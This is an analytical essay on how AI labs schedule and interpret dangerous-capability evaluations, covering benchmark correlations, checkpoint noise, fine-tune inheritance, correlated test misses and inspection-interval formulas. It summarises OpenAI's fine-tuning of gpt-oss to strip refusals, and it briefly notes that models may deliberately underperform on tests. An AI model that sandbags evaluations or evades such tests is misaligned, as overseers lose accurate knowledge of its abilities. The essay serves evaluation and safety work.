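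Most evidence about either correlation comes from ordinary benchmarks, such as exam questions and software repair tasks. Companies have published very little about how dangerous capability results vary across versions of one model, and no published study appears to measure how often an evaluation misses a crossing in both of two related versions.

### One general factor and what it leaves out

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. To measure this tendency, researchers put scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then find the first *principal component*, which is the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most of what is left, and so on. If ten benchmarks measured ten unrelated skills, each component would account for about a tenth of the variation.

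Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores among a large set of public models. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the first component's share of that variation at about 80%.

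Later work on newer models gives similar numbers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% among frontier models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

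A general score is therefore informative about a model that has not taken the specific tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an example from Anthropic's August Risk Report. An internal system called Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, but it scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index, with wide error bars.

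These percentages should be used with caution because they describe differences between very unequal models, from small free ones to the best available. Versions of the same model are much closer in general ability, so general ability explains less of the difference between their scores. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in a test's scores across all models, and skills specific to that test account for the other 20%. If a group of versions has a spread in general ability only a third as wide, and the same spread in specific skills, the general part of the variance shrinks ninefold, from 80 to 8.9, and its share falls to 8.9 / 28.9, or 31%. The specific skills would probably be closer together too, so the true share may be higher than 31%, but 80% is the wrong figure to use for versions of one model.

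The general factor may also leave out a dangerous skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, although some pairs in its data are based on as few as five models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a small second component, barely distinguishable from noise, that distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. If this component is real, it matters here because agentic skill is a large part of what cyber and autonomy evaluations try to measure.

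### How much do neighbouring checkpoints differ?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gives the most direct evidence. Anthropic ran its dangerous capability evaluations on several checkpoints with safety training, several helpful-only checkpoints and the release candidate. Some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic had seen the same thing in earlier Claude 4 models. For many tests, it therefore reported the highest score that any checkpoint achieved.

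If those differences are real, a lab that tests only its final checkpoint could miss a capability that is stronger in an earlier one. But Anthropic did not say how large the differences were, and some may be noise. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate ability. If six checkpoints are equally capable and random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the six will score about 2.5 points too high on average. For a safety test, overstating ability is the better error, because it causes false alarms rather than misses.

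*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) measured how much scores change from one checkpoint to the next. Among the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science question set, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The paper defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last *n* checkpoint scores divided by their mean.

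They also trained 20 small models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. The benchmarks that were noisy across these models were mostly the same ones that were noisy across the final checkpoints of one run (*R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A lab can therefore estimate much of this noise from checkpoints it already has. Averaging several checkpoints reduced the noise and improved predictions about larger models. In safety testing, however, averaging dilutes a sudden gain. If the latest of five checkpoints has jumped by 10 points, the average rises by only 2.

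A frontier model in the middle of reinforcement learning may change much faster than a small one near the end of its run. The choice of questions adds further error. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes a team that chose between checkpoints using 36 questions. At an accuracy near 50%, a score from 36 questions has a margin of error of about ±16 points. When the team tested with 500 samples, the same checkpoint ranked first, but the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise.

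Similar checkpoints can be compared more precisely if both answer the same questions, because only the questions on which their results differ affect the comparison. If two checkpoints get different results on 10% of 36 shared questions, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 10 points. If each had answered its own random set of 36, the margin would be about 23 points. With 500 shared questions and the same 10% difference, the margin is just under 3 points.

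Agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a software benchmark from three models and concluded that improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) repeated a reinforcement learning run with minor changes, and the resulting models differed by about 2 points. But testing the same one of those models twice changed its score by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks.

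Many dangerous capability tests are small. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 52 questions, so a model that answers half of them correctly has a margin of error of nearly 14 points on its score. A 3-point rise between two weekly checkpoints is almost no evidence that the model has improved, and a flat score does not show that it has stayed the same.

### Do fine-tunes inherit their parent's result?

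Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted public models' answers by averaging the answers of each model's closest relatives, meaning the models it came from and those made from it. They compared the predictions with real scores for 18 descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Some were fine-tunes and others were merges, which combine the weights of several models.

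The correlation was 0.37 overall. It was higher for multi-step reasoning (0.61) and graduate-level science (0.43) than for following instructions (0.18), and Tamura and colleagues conclude that specialised knowledge and complex reasoning stay closer to the parent. Eighteen models are too few to support much of this. By the usual formula, the overall correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. In a second test, on a more varied set of 200 models, the overall correlation was 0.52, and the correlations for reasoning (0.38) and following instructions (0.37) were almost the same.

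A method that also used patterns in other models' scores did better in both tests, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.58. Tamura and colleagues report coming close to the best correlations with as few as ten test results per model. Ancestry seems to work much better alongside a little direct testing than in place of it.

Correlation is also an imperfect guide for a safety team, because it only measures whether a method ranks the descendants correctly. A threshold decision depends on how far a fine-tune drifts from its parent compared with the parent's margin below the threshold. If all 18 descendants had scored within a point of the parent, inheritance would have been safe even with a correlation of zero. Suppose that fine-tunes' scores follow a bell curve centered on their parent's score, with a standard deviation of 3 points. About one descendant in 30,000 would then be above the threshold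 if the parent were 12 points below it, and about one in 21 if the parent were 5 points below.

The bell curve is the weakest assumption in that calculation, because developers do not choose fine-tuning data at random. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, specialised for cybersecurity, that was competitive with much larger models on cybersecurity benchmarks. A lab that judged it by its size or general scores would have underestimated its cybersecurity capabilities.

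The amount of fine-tuning between two versions also matters. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes a way to check whether one model descends from another. In tests on small image-recognition networks, similarity to the ancestor fell with each round of fine-tuning but stayed above the level of unrelated models. If language models behave the same way, a test of the ancestor should be weaker evidence about each successive generation.

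### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it had to consider whether test results for the model would carry over to modified versions, since anyone could fine-tune it after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what a capable attacker would. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Starting from a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, they first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks held up.

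For biology, the researchers also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests. The biggest change was on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which experts score about 20%. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

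The cybersecurity results were quite different. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles with a terminal and a browser, but its improvement on harder, professional puzzles was within the margin of error. Without hints, every model failed every attempt in five simulated networks. Several other ways of drawing out ability each added at most 4 points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and the browser supplied useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which more hacking practice did not fix.

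The fine-tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly every internal test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions were also below the threshold, and OpenAI released the model.

This is reasonably good evidence for inheritance, as long as the parent was tested without refusals and with a browser. Most of the biology gain came from those two changes, so a lab that had tested a helpful-only version with a browser would have seen much of it in advance. A lab that had tested only the version meant for release would have recorded a zero and applied it to every fine-tune.

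The study covers one model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and so may have had less left to gain. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get further. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, although in outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the fine-tuned model likewise performed at about o3's level on average. Most importantly, the model started below o3, so it had some room to improve before it reached High. The same gain could push a parent model that starts closer to the High threshold over it.

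A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour greatly but its knowledge very little. Removing refusals is one example. Another is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests ways to limit this effect. Its models differed in how misaligned they became, but their scores on most of eight general benchmarks stayed within a narrow band.

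Similar benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence of similar behaviour. Behaviour affects capability testing too, because a model that deliberately does badly will score below its real ability. The European code's condition on behavioural tendencies covers only differences that the company knows about, and a company that has run only the quick benchmarks would not know about them.

### Models that make the same mistakes

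The second correlation is between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

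Related models agreed more often. Two Llama models, one built from a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points of agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when the two models came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The correction subtracts this chance level from the observed match rate, then divides by the largest difference possible. If the two models match on 91%, their similarity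 is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' own version also accounts for which wrong answer each model tends to give and how confident it is.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers, so that shared ancestry would not explain the result. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. In the newer *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

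None of these figures can go directly into a calculation about repeated tests, because they mostly describe *which* mistake models make, and a tester needs to know whether models fail on the same occasions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Among models with similar accuracy, the correlation between different models' errors was 0.42. When Chen put the same questions to a single model repeatedly, the correlation was 0.80, so the model mostly failed on the same questions each time.

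The format of the test made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. This is discouraging for dangerous capability evaluations, because the more realistic ones are open-ended, so models can't answer them correctly by lucky guessing.

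### Why a second negative result adds so little

All of these studies measure models' mistakes on questions, whereas a miss is a test's failure to detect a crossing. The two share some causes. A test can miss a crossing because the model refuses, the prompt is poor, a necessary tool is unavailable or the task is broken. Testers normally use the same setup for the next checkpoint, so most of these problems will recur. For example, every safety-trained version of gpt-oss would probably have scored close to zero on the threat-creation questions, no matter how many OpenAI had tested.

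The effect is easy to calculate for two tests. Let *m* be the chance that each one misses a crossing, and *r* the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the probability that both tests miss if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance, the probability added by the correlation between misses. If each test misses 30% of crossings and the misses are independent, both miss 9%. With *r* = 0.8, both miss 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 25.8%. The second test then lowers the miss rate only from 30% to 25.8%, and when the first test misses, the second also misses 86% of the time.

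The value of 0.8 comes from Chen's repeated questions, and nobody has measured *r* for dangerous capability evaluations. The true value could be lower if versions differ a lot, or higher if one flaw in the setup causes most misses.

Chen shows that with three or more tests, the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine how often all of them fail. Chen assumes that with probability *π* something makes every test fail, and that otherwise each test fails independently with probability *a*. The chance that all *n* fail is then *π* + (1 − *π*)*a*<sup>*n*</sup>, which never drops below *π*. For *m* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.8, *π* is 25.5% and *a* is 6%. The table compares this with a milder assumption, that the difficulty of detecting a crossing varies smoothly, following a beta distribution. Each test on its own misses 30% of crossings.

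| Correlation *r* | Both of two tests miss | All of six miss: one shared cause | All of six miss: smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Chen's data is somewhat closer to the pessimistic assumption. In one experiment, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on just 17 problems.

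The lab in the running example began with a 39% chance of a crossing. Suppose that at the end of training it runs a screening test that misses 30% of crossings and has the same 10% false alarm rate as before. One negative result lowers the probability of a crossing to 18%. A second negative, on a closely related version, would lower it to 7% if the two tests' errors were independent, but only to 16% if misses and false alarms each had a correlation of 0.8 across the tests.

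A better test has the same problem. With the sensitivity of 0.9 from the original example, two independent screens would both miss 1% of crossings, and two with a correlation of 0.8 would both miss 8.2%. Repeating a test is also a poor way to confirm an alarm, because false alarms follow the same formula. With a false alarm rate of 10% and the same correlation, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 8.2%, so most false alarms would recur on the second test.

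The calculation gives every test the same chance of missing, but a model in training usually keeps improving, and a version far above the threshold is easier to detect than one that has just crossed it. A later test may therefore catch what an earlier one missed, unless a refusal or a missing tool keeps the score near zero at any level of ability.

Testers also have an advantage over people who combine models to answer questions, because one real success shows that a model can do a task. In the Colombian law study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key would not know which one to trust. A tester who sees a model complete a dangerous task has much less need to take a vote among models. This supports Anthropic's practice of keeping the highest score from any checkpoint. It also means that varied tests can add a good deal of information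 even when some of them fail.

The variety has to come from changes to the setup, such as a helpful-only version, different tools, new tasks or another team's prompts. In the table, reducing the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the chance that two tests both miss from 25.8% to 17.4%. Better elicitation can also help more than repeating the test. If it cuts the miss rate from 30% to 25%, one improved test misses fewer crossings than two runs of the old one at a correlation of 0.8.

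## How often should a model in training be tested?

Engineers have worked on a version of this question since at least the 1960s. A standby generator can break without anyone noticing until it is checked. Checking more often finds the fault sooner but costs more money. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out how to balance the two in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). A crossing is similar, because a model that has gained a dangerous skill may look much the same until someone tests it.

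*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) summarises the 1963 model. A fault occurs at a random time, each check costs a fixed amount, and each unit of time between the fault and its discovery costs another fixed amount. The best schedule minimises the expected total cost up to the fault's discovery.

### The square-root rule

Let *c* be the cost of a test, *λ* the average number of crossings a week, *d* the cost of each week that a crossing goes undetected, and *τ* the number of weeks between tests. Testing then costs *c*/*τ* a week. A crossing is about equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so on average it waits half an interval for the next one, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* shows for periodic checks in general. The expected cost of the delay is therefore *λdτ*/2 a week, and the total is

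*c*/*τ* + *λdτ*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*τ*² + *λd*/2, equals zero, which gives

*τ* = √(2*c* / (*λd*)).

In the running example, crossings happen once a year on average, so *λ* is 1/52, and a full assessment costs $200,000. Suppose each week that a crossing goes undetected costs $5 million. If the tests never miss, the best interval is √(2 × 200,000 × 52 / 5,000,000), or about 2.0 weeks. The total cost is then about $196,000 a week, half for tests and half for expected delay. Over 26 weeks the lab would run about 13 assessments for $2.5 million, which exceeds its $2 million budget and leaves nothing for the fine-tunes.

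The interval doesn't have to be exact. An interval *k* times the best one has a total cost of (*k* + 1/*k*)/2 times the minimum. If the lab spread the ten assessments it can afford evenly over the run, one every 2.6 weeks, its total cost would be only 3% above the minimum. Assessing every four weeks would raise that to 24%, and assessing only at the end would bring the total to about 6.4 times the minimum.

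The square-root rule assumes a constant crossing rate, but the theory also allows for one that changes. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) lets the frequency of checks vary continuously over time. Kaio and Osaki developed this into a method that in effect applies the square-root rule at each moment with the current failure rate. They tried it on a system that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The exact schedule had a first check after 123 units of time, then gaps of 77, 70 and 67. Their method and two other approximations cost at most 0.5% more than that schedule. A lab can therefore use the simple formula and concentrate on its inputs.

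### When tests are wrong

If each test detects a crossing with probability *s*, and misses are independent, the lab needs 1/*s* tests on average to find one. The first comes half an interval after the crossing on average, and each further test adds a full interval. The mean delay is therefore *τ*/2 + *τ*(1/*s* − 1), or *τ*(1/*s* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

*τ* = √(*c* / (*λd*(1/*s* − 1/2))).

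For the example lab, the best interval is 1.8 weeks at a sensitivity of 0.9 and 1.2 weeks at 0.5. Kaio and Osaki derive an equivalent correction. They also show that the first interval should be longer than the rest, because the inspector knows that the system works at the start, but after a negative result, the check may have missed a fault. In their example with a 10% miss rate and no false alarms, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and later ones every 13.4. A lab that starts from a model clearly below the threshold can likewise wait a little longer before its first test.

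This advice to test more often when tests are weak holds only if misses are independent. With a miss rate of 30%, the formula gives an interval of 1.5 weeks. If most misses instead have a shared cause, as in the pessimistic example in the previous section, 25.5% of crossings escape every test, however often it is repeated. Each test detects the other crossings 94% of the time, so the best interval rises to 2.2 weeks. A lab that suspects a shared cause should test less often and use the freed resources for more varied tests.

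False alarms add to the cost of testing. The lab's screening test costs $5,000, but if 10% of screens lead to an unnecessary $200,000 assessment, each screen costs about $25,000 on average. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the higher cost lengthens the best screening interval from 2.0 days to 4.6.

Results also take time to arrive, so a two-week assessment delays each discovery by another two weeks, whatever the interval between tests. At the assumed values, each week of waiting adds about $96,000 a week to the expected cost of delay, so the lab could afford to pay a good deal for faster results. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that take time and sometimes miss, but to use it a lab would still need to know the sensitivity of its tests. That sensitivity may be falling, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model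 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Can anyone estimate the cost of delay?

Because of the square root, a hundredfold error in *d* changes the best interval only tenfold. With perfect tests, that interval is about 20 weeks if an undetected week costs $50,000, two weeks at $5 million and a day and a half at $500 million. A lab with that much uncertainty about *d* would still not know whether to run one assessment or a dozen.

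*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the few published figures that could stand in for *d*. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divides this among ten kinds of attack. It then estimates how many more attacks a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would make possible and how often those would succeed, and adjusts the result for who can use the model. The last column of the table applies the square-root rule to these figures, assuming a perfect assessment that costs $200,000 and one crossing a year.

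| Who can use the model | Extra cyber harm a year | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Over 10 weeks |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | 1.8 weeks |
| Any customer | $67.9 billion | 21 hours |
| Anyone, because the weights are public | $135.8 billion | 15 hours |

The $5 million assumed earlier is close to the figure for vetted customers, about $6 million a week. The last two rows overstate the cost of missing a crossing, because much of the harm would occur without one. By the same estimates, a model that never completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network would still cause about $50 billion of extra harm a year if anyone could use it. Anterola and colleagues propose a first completed attack as the lowest cyber threshold, so the skill tied to that threshold accounts for about $18 billion of the annual harm. Using that figure, the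 interval for general release is 1.7 days, still far less than an assessment takes. A lab cannot run a full assessment every day, so in practice it should finish one before release.

The first row is the relevant one for a model in training, and its estimate is probably too low. It covers only cyberattacks, by staff who misuse the model or outsiders who steal it. It leaves out what a model might do by itself while running programs during reinforcement learning. Anterola and colleagues say that their inputs are illustrative guesses, and they give a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the $500 billion starting point. They give no figure for biological weapons because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks from which to estimate one.

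The lab also needs to know how much harm an earlier discovery would prevent. If its managers would have kept using the model under the same security, finding the crossing sooner would not reduce the harm.

No one can currently estimate *d* to within a factor of ten, and for biology even a factor of a hundred may be optimistic. But the formula can be used in reverse to find the value of *d* that a given interval implies, which is 2*c*/(*λτ*²). At the example's costs, a lab that assesses its models every six months is acting as if an undetected week costs about $31,000. The figure rises to $123,000 at three months and $1.3 million at four weeks. Managers may agree that $31,000 is too low even if they can't agree on the cost of an undetected crossing.

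### Letting the margin set the interval

So far we have assumed that a crossing is equally likely in any week. But a test also gives the lab an estimate of how far the model is below the threshold, and a crossing next week is much less likely if that margin is large. Maintenance engineers use the same kind of information. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) describes a rule that schedules the next inspection early enough to keep the chance of an earlier failure below a chosen limit.

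Suppose that a model is 10 points below the threshold on some test and improves by 1 point a week on average. After *t* weeks, its actual gain varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2√*t* points. If the gains follow a bell curve, the chance that the model is over the threshold after *t* weeks is

Φ((*t* − 10) / (2√*t*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The result is about 0.2% after two weeks, 2% after three and 7% after four. The fourth week adds more risk than the first three combined. At the average rate the model would need ten weeks to cross, so a lab that planned around the average would test far too late.

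The next table shows how long the lab can wait if it wants to keep this chance below 1% or 5%.

| Margin at the last test | Longest wait, 1% limit | Longest wait, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 7.4 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| 10 points | 2.6 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 5 points | 0.8 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 2 points | 1 day | 2 days |

Each time the margin halves, the wait falls by more than half. These figures cover only the checkpoint that exists on the day of the next test. If scores can fall as well as rise, an earlier checkpoint may have been over the threshold even though the latest is not. The chance that any checkpoint so far has been over the threshold is about 0.4% after two weeks, 3.5% after three and 10% after four. These larger figures apply if staff use the checkpoints as they appear.

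The table also assumes that the lab knows the margin exactly, but on the 52-question biology test mentioned earlier, the standard error can be roughly 7 points. A model that appears to be 10 points below the threshold then has about a 7% chance of being over it already, and a 14% chance after two more weeks of training. With 500 questions, the chance after two weeks is 1.3%. A lab that wants to use its margin to justify longer gaps between tests therefore needs tests with more questions.

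The rate of improvement is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues read the scores of three successive models off charts of Anthropic's general capability index. The scores were 145 in November 2025, 152 in February 2026 and 161 in April. The last gain was about 1 point a week, more than three times the earlier trend of 16 points a year. A lab 10 points below a threshold on that scale would expect to reach it in about 32 weeks at the old rate, but in fewer than 10 at the new one. On its separate index, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on that index in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. These indexes compare finished models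 and measure general ability, so they are weak evidence of weekly gains in one dangerous skill, but they do show that a lab should plan for faster progress than its historical average.

A more basic objection is that a dangerous skill might not develop gradually. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers have no good reason to assume that weaker "precursor" skills will appear first. If they don't, the margin could stay large until the dangerous skill appears, giving no warning. The lab can allow for this by using the square-root rule to set a maximum interval and using the margin only to shorten it. For example, if one crossing in four is a sudden jump, jumps happen once every four years and the maximum interval is about four weeks. The lab would then test after four weeks instead of seven if the margin were 20 points, and still after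 two and a half weeks if it were 10.

The interval between tests should also have a minimum. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) schedules inspections according to how worn a system is, but in its example they are never less than 1,000 hours apart, which prevents endless checks. For an AI lab, the minimum is the time an assessment takes. At a margin of 5 points, staying within the 1% limit requires a new result in under a week. If an assessment takes two weeks, no schedule can meet the limit, and the lab should strengthen its safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold.

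A more elaborate rule might not be much better than this simple combined one. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reviews research on single structural components. It reports that inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the chance of failure passes a fixed limit, costs about as much as following a computer-optimised strategy. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI models.

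### Weeks, compute or capability?

A lab can space its tests by weeks, training compute or measured capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that nobody can run evaluations constantly, so developers set a safety buffer in effective compute or in months. The buffer has to cover both the gap between tests and the time needed to prepare safeguards. In the margin example, a lab that tests every two weeks and needs four more weeks to prepare must allow for six weeks of progress. The model gains 6 points on average in that time, but to keep the chance of crossing the threshold below 1%, the lab has to set the alert about 17 points below it.

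Testing intervals set in weeks are the easiest for an outsider to check, and they also cover improvements that use little compute, such as better prompts. But a fixed number of weeks allows more progress when a lab speeds up. Intervals set in compute adjust for that automatically, as long as each unit of compute keeps producing about the same gain. A new training method or dataset can change that gain. Effective compute is meant to correct for this, but calculating it requires measuring the model's performance.

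Rules based on multiples of compute also put tests further apart as a run continues. In the example two sections ago, a twofold rule led to tests after about 6, 12 and 23 weeks, so the longest gap came near the end. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, each gap allows the same gain in capability. That is reasonable while the margin is large, but the margin shrinks during the run, so the last gap should allow a smaller gain than the first.

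Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposes the opposite pattern. A developer with a new algorithm or dataset would first train with far less compute than the leading model used, then pause to see how much better the result was than expected. Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, automatic tests would come at exponentially shorter intervals. Training would stop automatically if scores jumped or if early results suggested the model would far exceed the current frontier.

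Shortening the interval is right for a model approaching a threshold, as it is for Kaio and Osaki's ageing system, but the exponential pace is harder to justify. Under the square-root rule, the interval should halve only when the crossing rate quadruples. A lab that halved its interval with each tenfold increase in compute would test 16 times as often at 10<sup>26</sup> operations as at 10<sup>22</sup>, which makes sense only if the crossing rate has risen 256-fold. Hillebrandt gives no evidence of such a rise. A fixed starting point also goes out of date as models grow. Stopping at every jump would cause many false alarms, because scores vary so much between neighbouring checkpoints. Hillebrandt recognises that repeated testing produces spurious jumps and suggests a statistical correction.

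Measured capability is the closest of the three units to what the lab cares about, but using it to schedule tests is partly circular, because the lab has to test a model to know that it has gained 5 points. A cheap general benchmark can track gains between assessments, though it may not reflect the dangerous skill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that frequent testing could guarantee consistent measurement, which is a good reason to keep a fixed maximum number of weeks between tests. The lab can also use compute and capability triggers to bring a test forward, but not to postpone it.

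### Gaps between tests and gaps in what they cover

The formulas above assume that each repeat of a test has a new chance of detecting a crossing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) assumes nearly the opposite, that running the same test again gives the same result. Under this assumption, new information comes only from newly written tests, or from tests of dangers that the model has just become capable of. Detection then depends on how well the tests cover each level of danger.

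Bova and colleagues place every danger on a single scale, *y*, from mild to severe. A model's true level at time *t* is *y<sub>t</sub>*, and it automatically fails any test for a higher level. The *test sensitivity function*, *r*(*y*), describes how well the tests cover each level, so that the chance of detecting something on a short stretch of the scale is about *r*(*y*) times its length. The testers' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects. It is at or below a given level *y* only if every test between *y* and *y<sub>t</sub>* finds nothing, which happens with probability

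*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫<sub>*y*</sub><sup>*y<sub>t</sub>*</sup> *r*(*u*) d*u*).

If *r* has a constant value *k*, the estimate is always too low, and its average error, or *bias*, soon settles at about 1/*k*. The chance that testers have noticed that the model has crossed a threshold *y*\* is 1 − exp(−*k*(*y<sub>t</sub>* − *y*\*)), which is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as the model moves further past the threshold.

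Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and a model that advances one unit per period. This table uses values of 2 for good coverage, 0.5 for weak coverage and 0.1 for almost none, which match their results.

| Coverage | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag, if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 periods |
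| Good up to level 6, then almost none | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 41% | 1.3 periods |

The last row shows why a lab shouldn't judge its tests by the average lag alone. The lag is shorter than when coverage is weak across the whole scale, but only because many of the slowest discoveries have become complete misses, which the average excludes. If the threshold is well inside the poorly covered part of the scale, the chance of a complete miss is over 80%.

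The model also implies that testing more often helps little when coverage is weak. Suppose coverage is 0.5 per point and the AI being tested gains one point a week. On average, it will be 2 points past the threshold, two weeks after crossing it, before any existing test can detect the crossing. If the lab tests weekly, waiting for the next test adds about half a week on average. Testing twice as often reduces the average delay from 2.5 weeks to 2.25, whereas doubling the coverage reduces it to 1.5.

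Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a lab to concentrate a limited testing budget. If the lab writes tests only for dangers just beyond its current estimate, its errors accumulate, because each estimate is too low and determines where the next tests go. If it writes tests only for the danger threshold, it can't tell that the model is getting closer, and it may cut its testing budget because nothing seems to be happening. They therefore recommend splitting each period's budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that a lab that starts late must spend more in less time, with less information about how fast the danger is growing. They don't say what the split should be, but the share for threshold tests should probably grow as the model approaches the threshold.

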